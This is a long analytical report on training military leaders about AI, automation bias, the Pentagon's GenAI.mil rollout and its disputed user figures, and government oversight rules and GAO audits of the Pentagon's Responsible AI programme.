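Telling people to check the data is not enough either. Thorough checking went with better results, since students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had examined 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent among those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also found that some people look at contradictory data without taking in the contradiction. Before trainees look at the screen, an instructor could ask them what reading would change their minds, though neither experiment tested this.

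Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day as the practice, so the results don't show whether the effect would last until an officer's next deployment. Because both groups received the warning, the experiment also can't show whether a warning is better than no warning. A warning may help, since people choosing between job candidates in another experiment checked the AI's recommendations more after learning that it could make errors. But as Pfaff notes, people often trust a generally reliable model even when they know that it sometimes fails.

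*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of earlier studies, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the spacecraft experiment, in which practice greatly reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. The review also finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. Even a good course may therefore do little for an analyst who has to handle several other jobs at the same time.

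### What courses teach, and what they test

Cruickshank describes two American AI courses for leaders who don't build AI systems. The Army's Military Intelligence Center of Excellence gives an overview of machine learning to experienced warrant officers, who are technical specialists with some authority to lead. They learn what AI failures look like and where they are likely to meet AI in intelligence work, then choose a problem from their own jobs and plan how AI could help with it. In 2023, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office was also trying out a course called "Lead AI", which aimed to make senior leaders aware of what AI can do.

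The warrant officers' course is the better model because it covers failure and has students apply what they learn to their own work. The planning exercise could be improved by also having students identify a task for which they would refuse to use AI. Cruickshank describes the courses' content but reports no results, so his article offers no evidence that graduates make better decisions.

Williams wanted officers to be taught about AI at every stage of their education, from before commissioning to the courses for generals and admirals. He cites Major General Mick Ryan of the Australian Army as another supporter of basic AI education for the military. Their case is plausible, but Williams supports it mostly with history. He argues, for example, that entrenched leaders were slow to accept air power between the world wars, and that the United States then spent two years working out how to use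 it. That is a reason for leaders to understand new technology, but it doesn't show that a classroom course would have given them that understanding.

The newest American training requirement is for specialists. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that AI will become a compulsory part of training for the Pentagon's cyber workforce, which has about 240,000 positions. The official in charge also wants to choose recruits by setting them realistic, strictly timed tasks and letting them use AI. He said he cared only about whether they could do the job now, not about their education or their 30 years of experience.

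Testing the decisions generals make is a good way to judge a course for them. A quiz can show that an officer knows the difference between accuracy and precision, but not that she will send back a list of targets because its precision is too low. In the West Point experiment, scores for AI knowledge did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

A staff college could test reliance with an ordinary class. Suppose it randomly chooses 20 of 40 officers to take the test before the course, and the other 20 take it afterwards. Each officer judges 40 AI outputs, 8 of which are wrong. If the first group catches 40 per cent of the errors and the second 60 per cent, the difference is probably large enough to detect, because each group has judged 160 wrong outputs. The college should also count how often officers reject correct outputs.

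Two additions would make the test more informative. First, the officers could estimate how many errors they caught, which would show whether the course had raised their confidence more than their skill. Horowitz and Kahn suspected that people who know a little about AI overrate their understanding, and a short course may have that effect. Second, the college could repeat the test six months later with different kinds of error.

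Senior leaders need a different exercise, because they seldom judge single outputs. An instructor could give a general the list of 590 flagged vehicles and only enough analysts to check 320 of them in time. The general could raise the threshold, ask for more analysts, delay the operation or strike unchecked targets. The instructor could then reveal what the flagged vehicles really were. Cruickshank recommends combining leaders' education with exercises and war games, and this exercise would test decisions that only leaders can make.

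### Advisers and better displays

An alternative is to train fewer leaders and give them better help. In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, Sweeney (2025) proposes placing AI engineers in ordinary units, where they would watch people work and build tools for them. One general who understands technology, operations and acquisition would direct the effort for six to ten years.

Sweeney, an Air Force officer, argues that normal postings are too short for this work. He quotes a senior member of a former US command who said that it takes a year to learn the job, and that after eighteen months "you're a lame duck". That leaves six months of effective work in a two-year posting. Short postings are also a problem for anyone who relies on courses, because each new commander has to be taught. If 1,000 commanders change jobs every two years and each new one needs a two-day course, the training takes 1,000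 working days a year.

Sweeney supports long postings with examples of successful innovators, such as Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for 33 years. These examples leave out leaders who spent a decade promoting a bad idea. To show what an embedded engineer would achieve, he describes an imaginary one. He is mainly concerned with getting AI into use, but he also wants engineers to look for bias and misuse in how operators use it, which comes close to testing their reliance on it.

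Advisers can answer harder questions than any course could teach a general to answer, but they have weaknesses that training doesn't remove. An engineer who built a tool is badly placed to tell the commander to stop using it, so the adviser and the builder should be different people. Advice also helps only if leaders want it. Only a minority of the officials in the UK exercise asked for more technical detail, and Robodebt went ahead despite the government lawyers' advice.

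Better design can help even when commanders have forgotten their training. A display could show "Of the last 100 vehicles flagged in this area, 16 were launchers", which spares the commander the calculation and is harder to misread than "95 per cent accurate". Every later commander would benefit without spending two days on a course. But the figure has to come from checked results in that area, and somebody has to insist on collecting them, because a supplier that can advertise 95 per cent has little reason to volunteer a figure of 16 per cent.

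Displays and staffing probably affect decisions about single outputs more than a commander's classroom training does. The case for training is stronger when leaders buy a system, set its threshold, decide how fast staff must work or order them to stop using it. An adviser can prepare those decisions, but the leader has to understand the advice well enough to act on it, and perhaps to explain to a superior why the operation will take another day.

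## Does understanding AI lead to adoption and to trust?

Armed forces often train people in AI so that they will use it. The usual reasoning is that training improves understanding, understanding builds trust, and trust leads to use. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, Major Christopher Clark, who leads the US Marine Corps' work on AI, said in July 2026 that some Marines start using AI at once while others are very hesitant, and that "training is really the key" to adoption.

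There is little evidence that classroom courses improve officers' decisions about AI, and in the spacecraft experiment, practice helped people catch only the kind of error they had practised on. Better understanding doesn't always raise trust. A commander who learns that only 16 per cent of the objects a classifier flags as launchers are launchers should trust it less than when she knew only that it was 95 per cent accurate. Good training raises trust in good systems and lowers it in bad ones, so a college that judges courses by how much they raise trust may reward the wrong ones.

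It is also doubtful that trust leads to use. Trust scores at West Point did not predict who would follow wrong advice, and people often use AI that they don't trust.

### Using AI without trusting it

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* that people's willingness to use AI can exceed their trust in it. They tested this in the United States with the conjoint method that Lushenko, one of the team, also used with war-college officers. They varied the features of AI systems in five fields: armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. They reported strong support for the paradox and ran a second experiment to look for people's reasons. *Beyond the machine*, a 2026 paper on public trust in AI, describes a tension between people's sense that the benefits outweigh the risks and their remaining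 worries about privacy, bias and control.

It can be sensible to use a system without trusting it. Suppose a clerk needs 50 minutes to write a letter. A chatbot drafts it in 5 minutes, but one draft in five is so wrong that she has to write the letter herself. She doesn't trust the chatbot, so she spends 10 minutes checking every draft. A letter now takes her 25 minutes on average, half the time it took before. A colleague who trusts the chatbot skips the check and finishes in 5 minutes, but uses it less well than she does because one in five of the letters sent out is bad.

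This works only for people who can check the AI themselves. Ordinary people don't operate armed drones or police cameras, so when they are willing to see AI used there, they are accepting someone else's use of it. They have to rely on the police or the air force to check it.

Balis and O'Neill argue that effective adoption of AI in military decision-making requires trust among operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. Commanders and operators have to trust the system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs. They consider trust in the surrounding organisation the hardest part, and they want armed forces to change their command structures, culture and careers as well as their software.

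The claim that effective adoption of AI requires trust at every level is based on earlier research and on interviews with experts and users, without a test of what happens when trust is missing at one level. People can adopt AI without trusting it, so the claim depends heavily on the word "effective". It is more convincing as an account of how the levels depend on one another. A minister can't inspect a model, so her trust in its output is really trust that analysts checked it and that operators reported its failures. The public is further away still and needs published results. If operators privately distrust a tool that their general praises, a survey showing high trust among generals would falsely reassure the minister.

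### An order to three million people

The US military has since run something close to a test of whether adoption needs trust or training. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial chatbots for sensitive but unclassified work. According to an official account, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), some staff learned of it from a pop-up and wondered if it was a cybersecurity test. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then wrote to all staff that he expected them to log in, learn the tool and make it part of their work immediately, and that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day".

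Lopez mentions online training for people new to AI. But a little over a week after GenAI.mil launched, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had yet to release comprehensive guides or formal training. One defence official complained that the chatbot drew on stored web pages by default. Users could switch this off, but he thought the average user would not know to look for the setting or understand why it mattered. Understanding settings like this would improve someone's work whether or not it changed their trust in the chatbot.

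Reactions among the troops varied. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the platform until someone told him which tasks it was for. An infantry corporal used it to write standard procedures for his company and said it covered points he hadn't thought of, though he warned people must check its facts. A reservist found its training plans acceptable but generic, and noticed that they left out military terms.

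People started using GenAI.mil anyway. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), announced more than a million users within two months. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number at 1.5 million and said that 50,000 people had signed up for training, with others on a waiting list. Even if all 50,000 had finished the training, they would have been only about one user in thirty.

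Formal training therefore can't explain most of the growth. Michael's explanation was that people already used chatbots at home and the department gave them one at work. That is plausible, but the access, the order and the posters all arrived together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Even with the order, more than half the department had apparently not used the platform six months later.

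Clark could still be right about the people who have held back, such as the Air Force leader who wanted clearer instructions. To find out, the Pentagon could fill training places from the waiting list by lottery and, three months later, compare the people it had trained with those still waiting. It should count both how often each group uses the chatbot and how many planted errors each group catches, because a course could easily increase use without helping people catch more errors.

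### Experts in the units

In May 2026 the Pentagon set up the GenAI.mil Task Force as a 180-day pilot. Collins (2026) reports in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* that the task force, led by Captains Ryan Hetrick and Anthony McHugh, places technical experts in operational units to build AI into the units' daily work. Sweeney similarly proposed placing engineers in ordinary Air Force units, but he wanted six to ten years under a single general.

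The task force began at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where the Pentagon said it aimed to cut some jobs from days to minutes. By November, Hetrick was reporting results from other projects, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His team, working from a tent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, built an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps) that he said cut one cyber job from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for officials protecting the football World Cup, cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The team relies on trained "champions" in each unit to spread the tools.

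Watching people work before building something for them is good human-centred design. Soldiers also learn on a task they already understand, so they are more likely to notice a wrong answer than they would be in a general course. But the task force exists to speed up adoption, and the figures come from its leader and measure only time. A 90-second report that sends officials to the wrong gate is worse than a correct one that took 20 minutes, and the team could have counted wrong reports before and after as easily as it timed them.

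### What the user figures count

The most widely reported figure for the platform is a rise from 80,000 users to 1.5 million, but accounts differ on when the count started and whom it covered. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reported in May that the 80,000 figure was from a year earlier. In June, Michael said it was from December. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, took 80,000 to be the number of people using the platform itself at launch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said that "maybe 80,000" people across the department had been using AI before the launch, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

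If Stanley is right, the starting figure covers AI use across the whole department, not only on this platform. It may also be too low, because the military already had several chatbots, including one that the Air Force has been phasing out in favour of GenAI.mil, and some staff were using public ones for office work. Some of the new users may only have switched tools.

The later figures are no clearer. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". Later that month the Department of War (2026) said that over 1.6 million "have used" GenAI.mil, which would include someone who tried it once in December. The number of prompts (the questions and instructions people type in) suggests that the second description is more accurate. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than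 57 million prompts by late May, or about 44 prompts per user since the launch. If the million people who had joined by early February had each sent one prompt a day since then, they alone would have sent about 100 million by late May.

The September figures are even harder to reconcile. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, gave the total as 1.7 million users at the start of the month. About three weeks later, Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, put the number slightly higher. If both figures counted users the same way, all 1.7 million earlier users and 300,000 new ones would have had to use GenAI.mil in the same week. ChatGPT and Grok had just joined Google's Gemini on the platform, which may have attracted many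 people, but the two figures more likely measure different things.

Even a perfect count of users would be a poor measure of trust. A corporal who checks every line, a clerk who pastes in text unread and a colonel who opened the site once because of a poster each count as one user. Voluntary use at least suggests that people find a tool worthwhile, but an order to use it every day weakens even that evidence.

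### What would show that the use is warranted

Use of an AI tool is warranted when staff follow it on the tasks it does well and, on other tasks, catch its mistakes or avoid using it. By mid-June the Pentagon had published no error rates for GenAI.mil. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) concluded that the quality of the work was still unproven. The department did not respond to her request for comment.

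Civilian agencies mostly count AI in similar ways. Rogelberg reports that US agencies listed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI last year, 70 per cent more than the year before. She also cites an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which found that five large agencies accounted for more than half of the reported uses and eleven small ones for 2 per cent. Brookings blamed staff shortages, a risk-averse culture, problems with purchasing and funding, and low public trust. These factors help explain which agencies have AI, but an agency with one well-tested tool may be better off than one with 200 untested ones.

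The civilian roll-out of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool has a published evaluation of a kind that GenAI.mil lacks. It showed that call workers followed the tool's flags more often when the flags were right, which log-in counts don't measure. The evaluation depended on an accidental software fault, but an office can get similar evidence by planting errors in practice cases.

Four kinds of record would help the Pentagon do the same:

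| | What to record | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Error rates** | The share of sampled outputs with a serious mistake, for each type of task | Staff may catch the mistakes or pass them on |
| **Overrides** | How often staff correct or reject right outputs, and how often wrong ones | A low total can mean good outputs or careless readers |
| **Checks made** | Whether staff open the documents behind an answer | People can look at evidence without taking it in |
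| **Tools abandoned** | Which tools staff stop using, and their reasons | Staff may drop a bad tool, or a good one after a single embarrassing mistake |

The records are most useful together. Suppose two offices each produce 1,000 drafts with a chatbot, 40 of them seriously wrong, and each office corrects 30 drafts, an override rate of 3 per cent. In the first office, 28 of the corrected drafts are seriously wrong, so 12 bad drafts get through. In the second, only 3 are, and the other 27 are good drafts that staff reword, so 37 bad drafts get through.

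Abandoned tools deserve more attention than they get. Pentagon staff had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by the spring, and the department presents such numbers as a success. If staff had dropped 90,000 of those agents within a month, the reason might have been healthy experimentation or agents that didn't work. The department would have to ask staff which it was, and staff under orders to use AI daily have a reason not to answer honestly. Some may keep the chatbot open and do the work by hand. Rogelberg cites a software company's survey in which more than half of the workers had bypassed AI tools to do a task manually.

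None of this need take much staff time. If reviewers checked 500 randomly chosen outputs of one type and found serious mistakes in 25, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was between about 3 and 7 per cent. At half an hour per output, the review would take 250 hours, compared with Michael's figure of 200 hours for writing a single report to Congress.

### From 200 hours to five

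That figure comes from the best-known claim about the platform's benefits. In his June talk, Michael said an official might load all the papers for a yearly report to Congress into the chatbot and have it draft the report. He said the work "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time" and that the official could now do it in five hours.

Michael was speaking in the voice of an imagined employee. He named no report, and it isn't clear that anyone timed one. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) repeats a similar story from a colleague, Jacob Glassman, about a real but unnamed report. A short-staffed team used GenAI.mil, came back about a week later and told him the report was their best in five years. This is some evidence that the tool helped, but the team was grading its own work, and we don't know how many hours they spent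 on it.

It is also unclear what the claimed five hours include. The official in Michael's example starts with "all the papers", and gathering those from other offices may be a large part of the original 200 hours. Someone also has to check the draft. If it contains 240 factual statements and each takes ten minutes to verify, checking adds 40 hours and brings the total to 45. That would still save more than three-quarters of the time, so the tool could be very useful even if the claim is inaccurate.

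The possible time saving is modest for the department as a whole. The department sent Congress about 1,400 required reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each report took 195 fewer hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 150 people in a workforce of some three million.

Congress requires these reports so that it can supervise the department. Its members are nontechnical decision-makers who will act on the text without knowing which sentences a chatbot wrote. Michael thinks the reports are repetitive and take up too much staff time, and many may be like that, but preparing one can also show officials that a programme is late. They may miss the delay if a chatbot just summarises last year's papers. To test the claim, the Pentagon could have one team write a report by hand and another write the same report with GenAI.mil, record all the hours each team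 spends, and ask reviewers who don't know which is which to look for errors and omissions.

### Does haste or caution cost more?

Supporters of a fast roll-out think the greater danger is that the military will fall behind. Stanley told an audience in September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" to competition with China. Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, estimated that generative AI could raise hourly output in the department by as much as 17 per cent, and argued that failure to adopt it had already harmed national security. That figure is an upper limit, projected before GenAI.mil existed. They also called for diligence, patience and workforce training.

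Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, makes the strongest argument about the downsides of caution. He thinks that if engineers define trustworthy AI, the military will get secure systems that break easily in the field, and if lawyers define it, the main result will be a way to assign blame. In both cases, he expects soldiers to leave the systems unused, as they have left other equipment that passed every laboratory test. He wants operators' trust to be the deciding standard and proposes that no AI system go into production until operators have assessed it.

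Plummer says the operators' definition would make adoption the measure of trustworthiness. That is dangerous because, as GenAI.mil shows, people may adopt a system because they were ordered to. His practical questions are better measures: whether a system works with a poor connection, whether it reduces the mental effort a task takes, whether staff can connect it to their other systems without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully. A unit could test all of these in an exercise. He should add how often the system is wrong and how often operators notice, since soldiers can come to trust a tool that misleads them.

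Critics of the fast launch worry about what people will do with a tool they don't understand. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells AI to the military, told DefenseScoop that people paste in too much, including planning details and tactics, to get a better answer. Others asked who would be responsible if a mistake injured someone. Michael replies that there are policies and guardrails, and that the same rules apply to a web browser. The comparison is limited because a chatbot, unlike a browser, writes new sentences that may match no source.

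With his remark about disarmament, Stanley was rejecting calls, from the head of Anthropic among others, to slow the development of more powerful AI. An army could reject those calls and still measure how often its current chatbot is wrong before telling everyone to use it daily.

Testing a tool on some staff first delays any benefit to the rest. Suppose an office of 1,000 people gives a chatbot to half its staff and makes the other half wait three months for the results. The office loses about 44,000 hours of work by waiting if the tool saves 17 per cent of a 40-hour week, but about 5,000 if it saves 2 per cent. It can't know which without a comparison group, and an organisation that gives the tool to everyone on the same day doesn't have one.

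The balance also depends on the task. Mistakes in a job description or a travel form are usually easy to correct, so a quick launch makes sense for those tasks, and the Pentagon was probably right not to wait for a perfect course. But in December soldiers were already asking whether they should use the platform to assess the risks of a rifle range or analyse the weather for a drone flight. The tool might save an hour on such tasks, but a missed hazard could kill someone. By July, Collins was listing risk assessments to guide operational planning among the administrative tasks the platform's first chatbot was designed to do.

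The Pentagon could have let everyone use AI for routine paperwork at once and released the riskier uses to a few randomly chosen units first. It had another chance to stagger access on 31 August, when staff gained access to both Grok and ChatGPT, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). If half the units had received the new chatbots a month later, the department could have learned whether the extra choice improved anyone's work.

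## What do governments require of the people who deploy AI, and do they meet it?

The Pentagon has promised since 2021 to train the people who use its AI, but in December 2025, before it had released formal training, it told all its staff to use chatbots daily. Other governments have made similar promises. Some of these promises are law, some are orders that a minister can change, and some are not binding.

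| Rule | Who has to act | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political Declaration (2023)** | States that endorse it | Train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias | Political promise |
| **US Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | Pentagon officials and commanders | Train operators and commanders of autonomous weapons; give operators displays they can understand | Binding order within the department |
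| **Six Responsible AI tenets (2021)** | Pentagon offices, services and agencies | Set up oversight, write the tenets into requirements, monitor systems, train staff | Memo |
| **"AI-first" strategy (January 2026)** | The same bodies | Adopt AI faster and measure its effect on missions | Memo from the defence secretary |
| **JSP 936 (2024)** | UK Ministry of Defence | Name a responsible senior officer, assess ethical risks, make sure the relevant people understand the system | Mandatory within the ministry |
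| **Memorandum M-25-21 (2025)** | US federal agencies | Test high-impact AI and train its operators | Binding on agencies, with waivers |
| **EU AI Act, Article 4** | Suppliers and users of AI | Ensure that staff have enough AI literacy | Law since February 2025, reopened by the 2026 Omnibus |
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Suppliers of high-risk AI | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it | Law, with duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

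### Rules for armed forces

The training clause of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it, so it applies to a minister who signs off on a targeting system. More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration has no inspectors, and its standard is only that people understand a system "sufficiently", so a state could claim to comply after giving its generals half an hour of training.

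Directive 3000.09 is more demanding, at least for autonomous weapons. Besides the senior approvals, it requires training that helps operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. Operators must also have a display they can readily understand and clear steps for switching functions on and off. These requirements are close to what human-centred designers would ask for. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. A defence secretary can also rewrite the directive, although since December 2023 Congress has required the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any change.

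The Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy also applies to software such as Maven, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover. The policy's six tenets cover governance, troops' trust, how the department develops and buys AI, the requirements it writes, cooperation with allies and researchers, and the workforce. In 2022 the department turned them into a plan with 64 lines of effort. The tenets have little force of their own. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed a recent congressional audit of the policy, told NPR in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She contrasted the memo with a department instruction, though she said people who build AI at the Pentagon understood that it was important. Directive 3000.09 does require AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2022 plan, so a binding order depends partly on a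 plan that the department is free to leave unfinished.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the executive branch for Congress, summarises the changes in *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that Czyz directed. The strategy set new timelines and required the department to measure how AI affects its missions. It also defined Responsible AI as using models free from "usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. These constraints are the rules that AI companies set for their customers.

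A reasonable argument for this is that an elected government, not a software company, should decide which lawful operations its armed forces carry out. But that argument has little to do with the tenets, which are about how the department tests and oversees a system. A supplier may also forbid a use because it knows the model is unreliable at it, and removing the restriction does not make the model more reliable.

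In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO's answer also appeals partly to speed. It argues, as the 2022 plan did, that troops will adopt AI quickly and confidently only if the department develops it responsibly. The rapid adoption of GenAI.mil weakens that argument. A better reason for the tenets is that someone who monitors a system can find out that it is wrong.

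Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is mandatory within the ministry. Each major part of the ministry needs a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects must assess their ethical risks and send the most serious ones to a higher level for approval. The ministry's principles also require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs. JSP 936 is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers every kind of AI, including planning software. Suppliers have to follow it only where the ministry writes it into a contract.

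### Rules for civilian agencies

American agencies had a year from April 2025 to apply the safeguards in memorandum M-25-21 to their high-impact AI, and were supposed to stop using any system that still fell short. In July 2025, GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten bodies that help oversee them, according to FedScoop's *AI requirements are racking up across government, GAO says*. An agency head with no technical training has to rely on someone else to identify which of the 94 matter for a particular purchase.

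The EU AI Act applies to both companies and public bodies. Article 4, in the 2024 text, required suppliers and users of AI to do their best to give staff a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, taking into account their training, the setting and the people the system would affect. This duty could cover a benefits director as well as her caseworkers. The Act named no fine for breaking Article 4 and left penalties to national law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Omnibus package of amendments, to replace this duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy. A public body that relies on Article 4 should therefore read the amended wording instead of the 2024 text.

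Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI, which includes systems for deciding who gets public benefits, so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and decide not to use the system, override it or stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

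Few laws mention automation bias by name, but requiring only awareness of it is a low standard. In the spacecraft experiment, a warning alone did not prepare most students for the aid's first failure. A supplier might argue that a paragraph in the manual makes an overseer aware, so the requirement could create the false security that Green worries about in oversight rules. The law would be stronger if suppliers had to show how many planted errors trained overseers catch.

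Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Armed forces are exempt from the Act when they use a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how the system is used, not who owns it. An army that uses an image classifier to find rocket launchers is exempt, but the Act applies if it lends the classifier to the police to watch a demonstration. European governments can still set rules for their own forces, but the ranking tool described earlier could enter service in Europe without anyone having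 to satisfy Article 14.

### The Pentagon's plan, four years on

GAO published its audit on 14 October 2026. By April of that year, after the department had worked on the plan for nearly four years, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. That number is hard to interpret because it gives every effort the same weight. Appointing a lead for Responsible AI, one of the first efforts the services and agencies completed, takes a signature, while setting up a way to monitor models in use could take years.

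The Responsible AI Working Council, a forum for staff across the department that was meant to coordinate this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting hold of other services' practices while they built their own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO warned that the council could lapse again because it still has no charter that sets out its members' duties or how often they meet.

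The division that runs the programme had ten authorised posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three of them by February 2026. Its parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. That office reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

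In February, officials knew of 378 uses of AI in the department. Three people each working 1,800 hours a year could spend about 14 hours a year on each use, and ten people could spend about 48. These figures are only a rough guide to the shortage because the division provides guidance and the services do most of the checking. But six of the ten organisations GAO surveyed said exchanging tools and lessons would help them, as ExecutiveGov reported, and the central staff are responsible for arranging such exchanges.

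Some of the confusion predates the vacancies. In November 2024, the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported that the rest of the Pentagon was unclear about the AI office's role because two of the office's founding documents were still drafts. The office now has a chartering directive, which GAO cites, so at least one part of the problem was fixable.

### Ten officials, ten projects

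GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. These included the five military services it selected, Cyber Command and three agencies. Automatic target recognition and software agents were among the projects.

| Answer | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| **Had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in guidance** | 9 |
| **Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance** | 7 |
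| **Had identified risks in using the system in operations** | 6 |
| **Said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets** | 4 |
| **Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs after deployment** | 3 |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four officials in the fourth row said "no requirements" for the project matched the tenets. This could mean that nobody had written any, so the officials were not necessarily admitting to a breach. Czyz also pointed out that some projects were at an early stage. But a supplier only has to deliver what the requirements specify. If they don't mention monitoring, the supplier doesn't have to provide it, and adding it later will probably cost the department more.

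Similarly, the three officials who didn't know about monitoring may be running projects that someone else will monitor. The other seven said monitoring would take place, which is a forecast about their own work. The six officials who had identified risks deserve credit for doing so and shouldn't be counted as the bad cases, since four officials had identified no operational risk.

GAO chose the ten projects rather than drawing them at random, so they can't show what is typical of the department. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil and Hegseth's strategy, so it can't show how either affected oversight. Its individual comments are more useful. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where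 much of the riskiest work presumably takes place. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. More headquarters staff would not solve that second problem, but a buyer could require disclosure in the contract.

GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The department agreed by email with both recommendations. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed, so its record on earlier advice is more informative.

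### A workforce that nobody can count

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had described the kinds of work involved, but it hadn't labelled the posts in its personnel databases or decided who should do so. According to Defense One (2023), the department partly agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations but argued that GAO had confused defining a workforce with identifying work roles.

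Given the department's record, an email of agreement is weak evidence that anything will change. In August 2024 the department promised to label the posts by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by March 2027, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had not updated GAO, which rated one recommendation as partly met and the other two as open. In its October 2026 audit, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on its earlier advice about the AI workforce and collaboration.

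Without a count of the people who need training, the department cannot show how far it has met its promise to train them. If it had trained 9,000 people, for example, it would have nearly finished if 10,000 needed training, but would have reached only 15 per cent if 60,000 did. The count that GAO wants also covers mainly specialists, such as computer scientists. A colonel who approves targets with Maven's help may not belong to the "AI workforce", although the Political Declaration's training clause plainly covers her.

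### Buying without experts

Federal agencies have a related problem when they buy AI. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of government. Officials said they lacked access to data scientists who could evaluate a supplier's proposal or assess a system's performance, according to Collins (2026) in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*. They also struggled to understand what AI would cost.

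Biometric Update reported in *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* that the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a mapping model's outputs with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. A contracting officer who had learned to ask who owns the results would have found the problem before anyone signed, without a data scientist's help.

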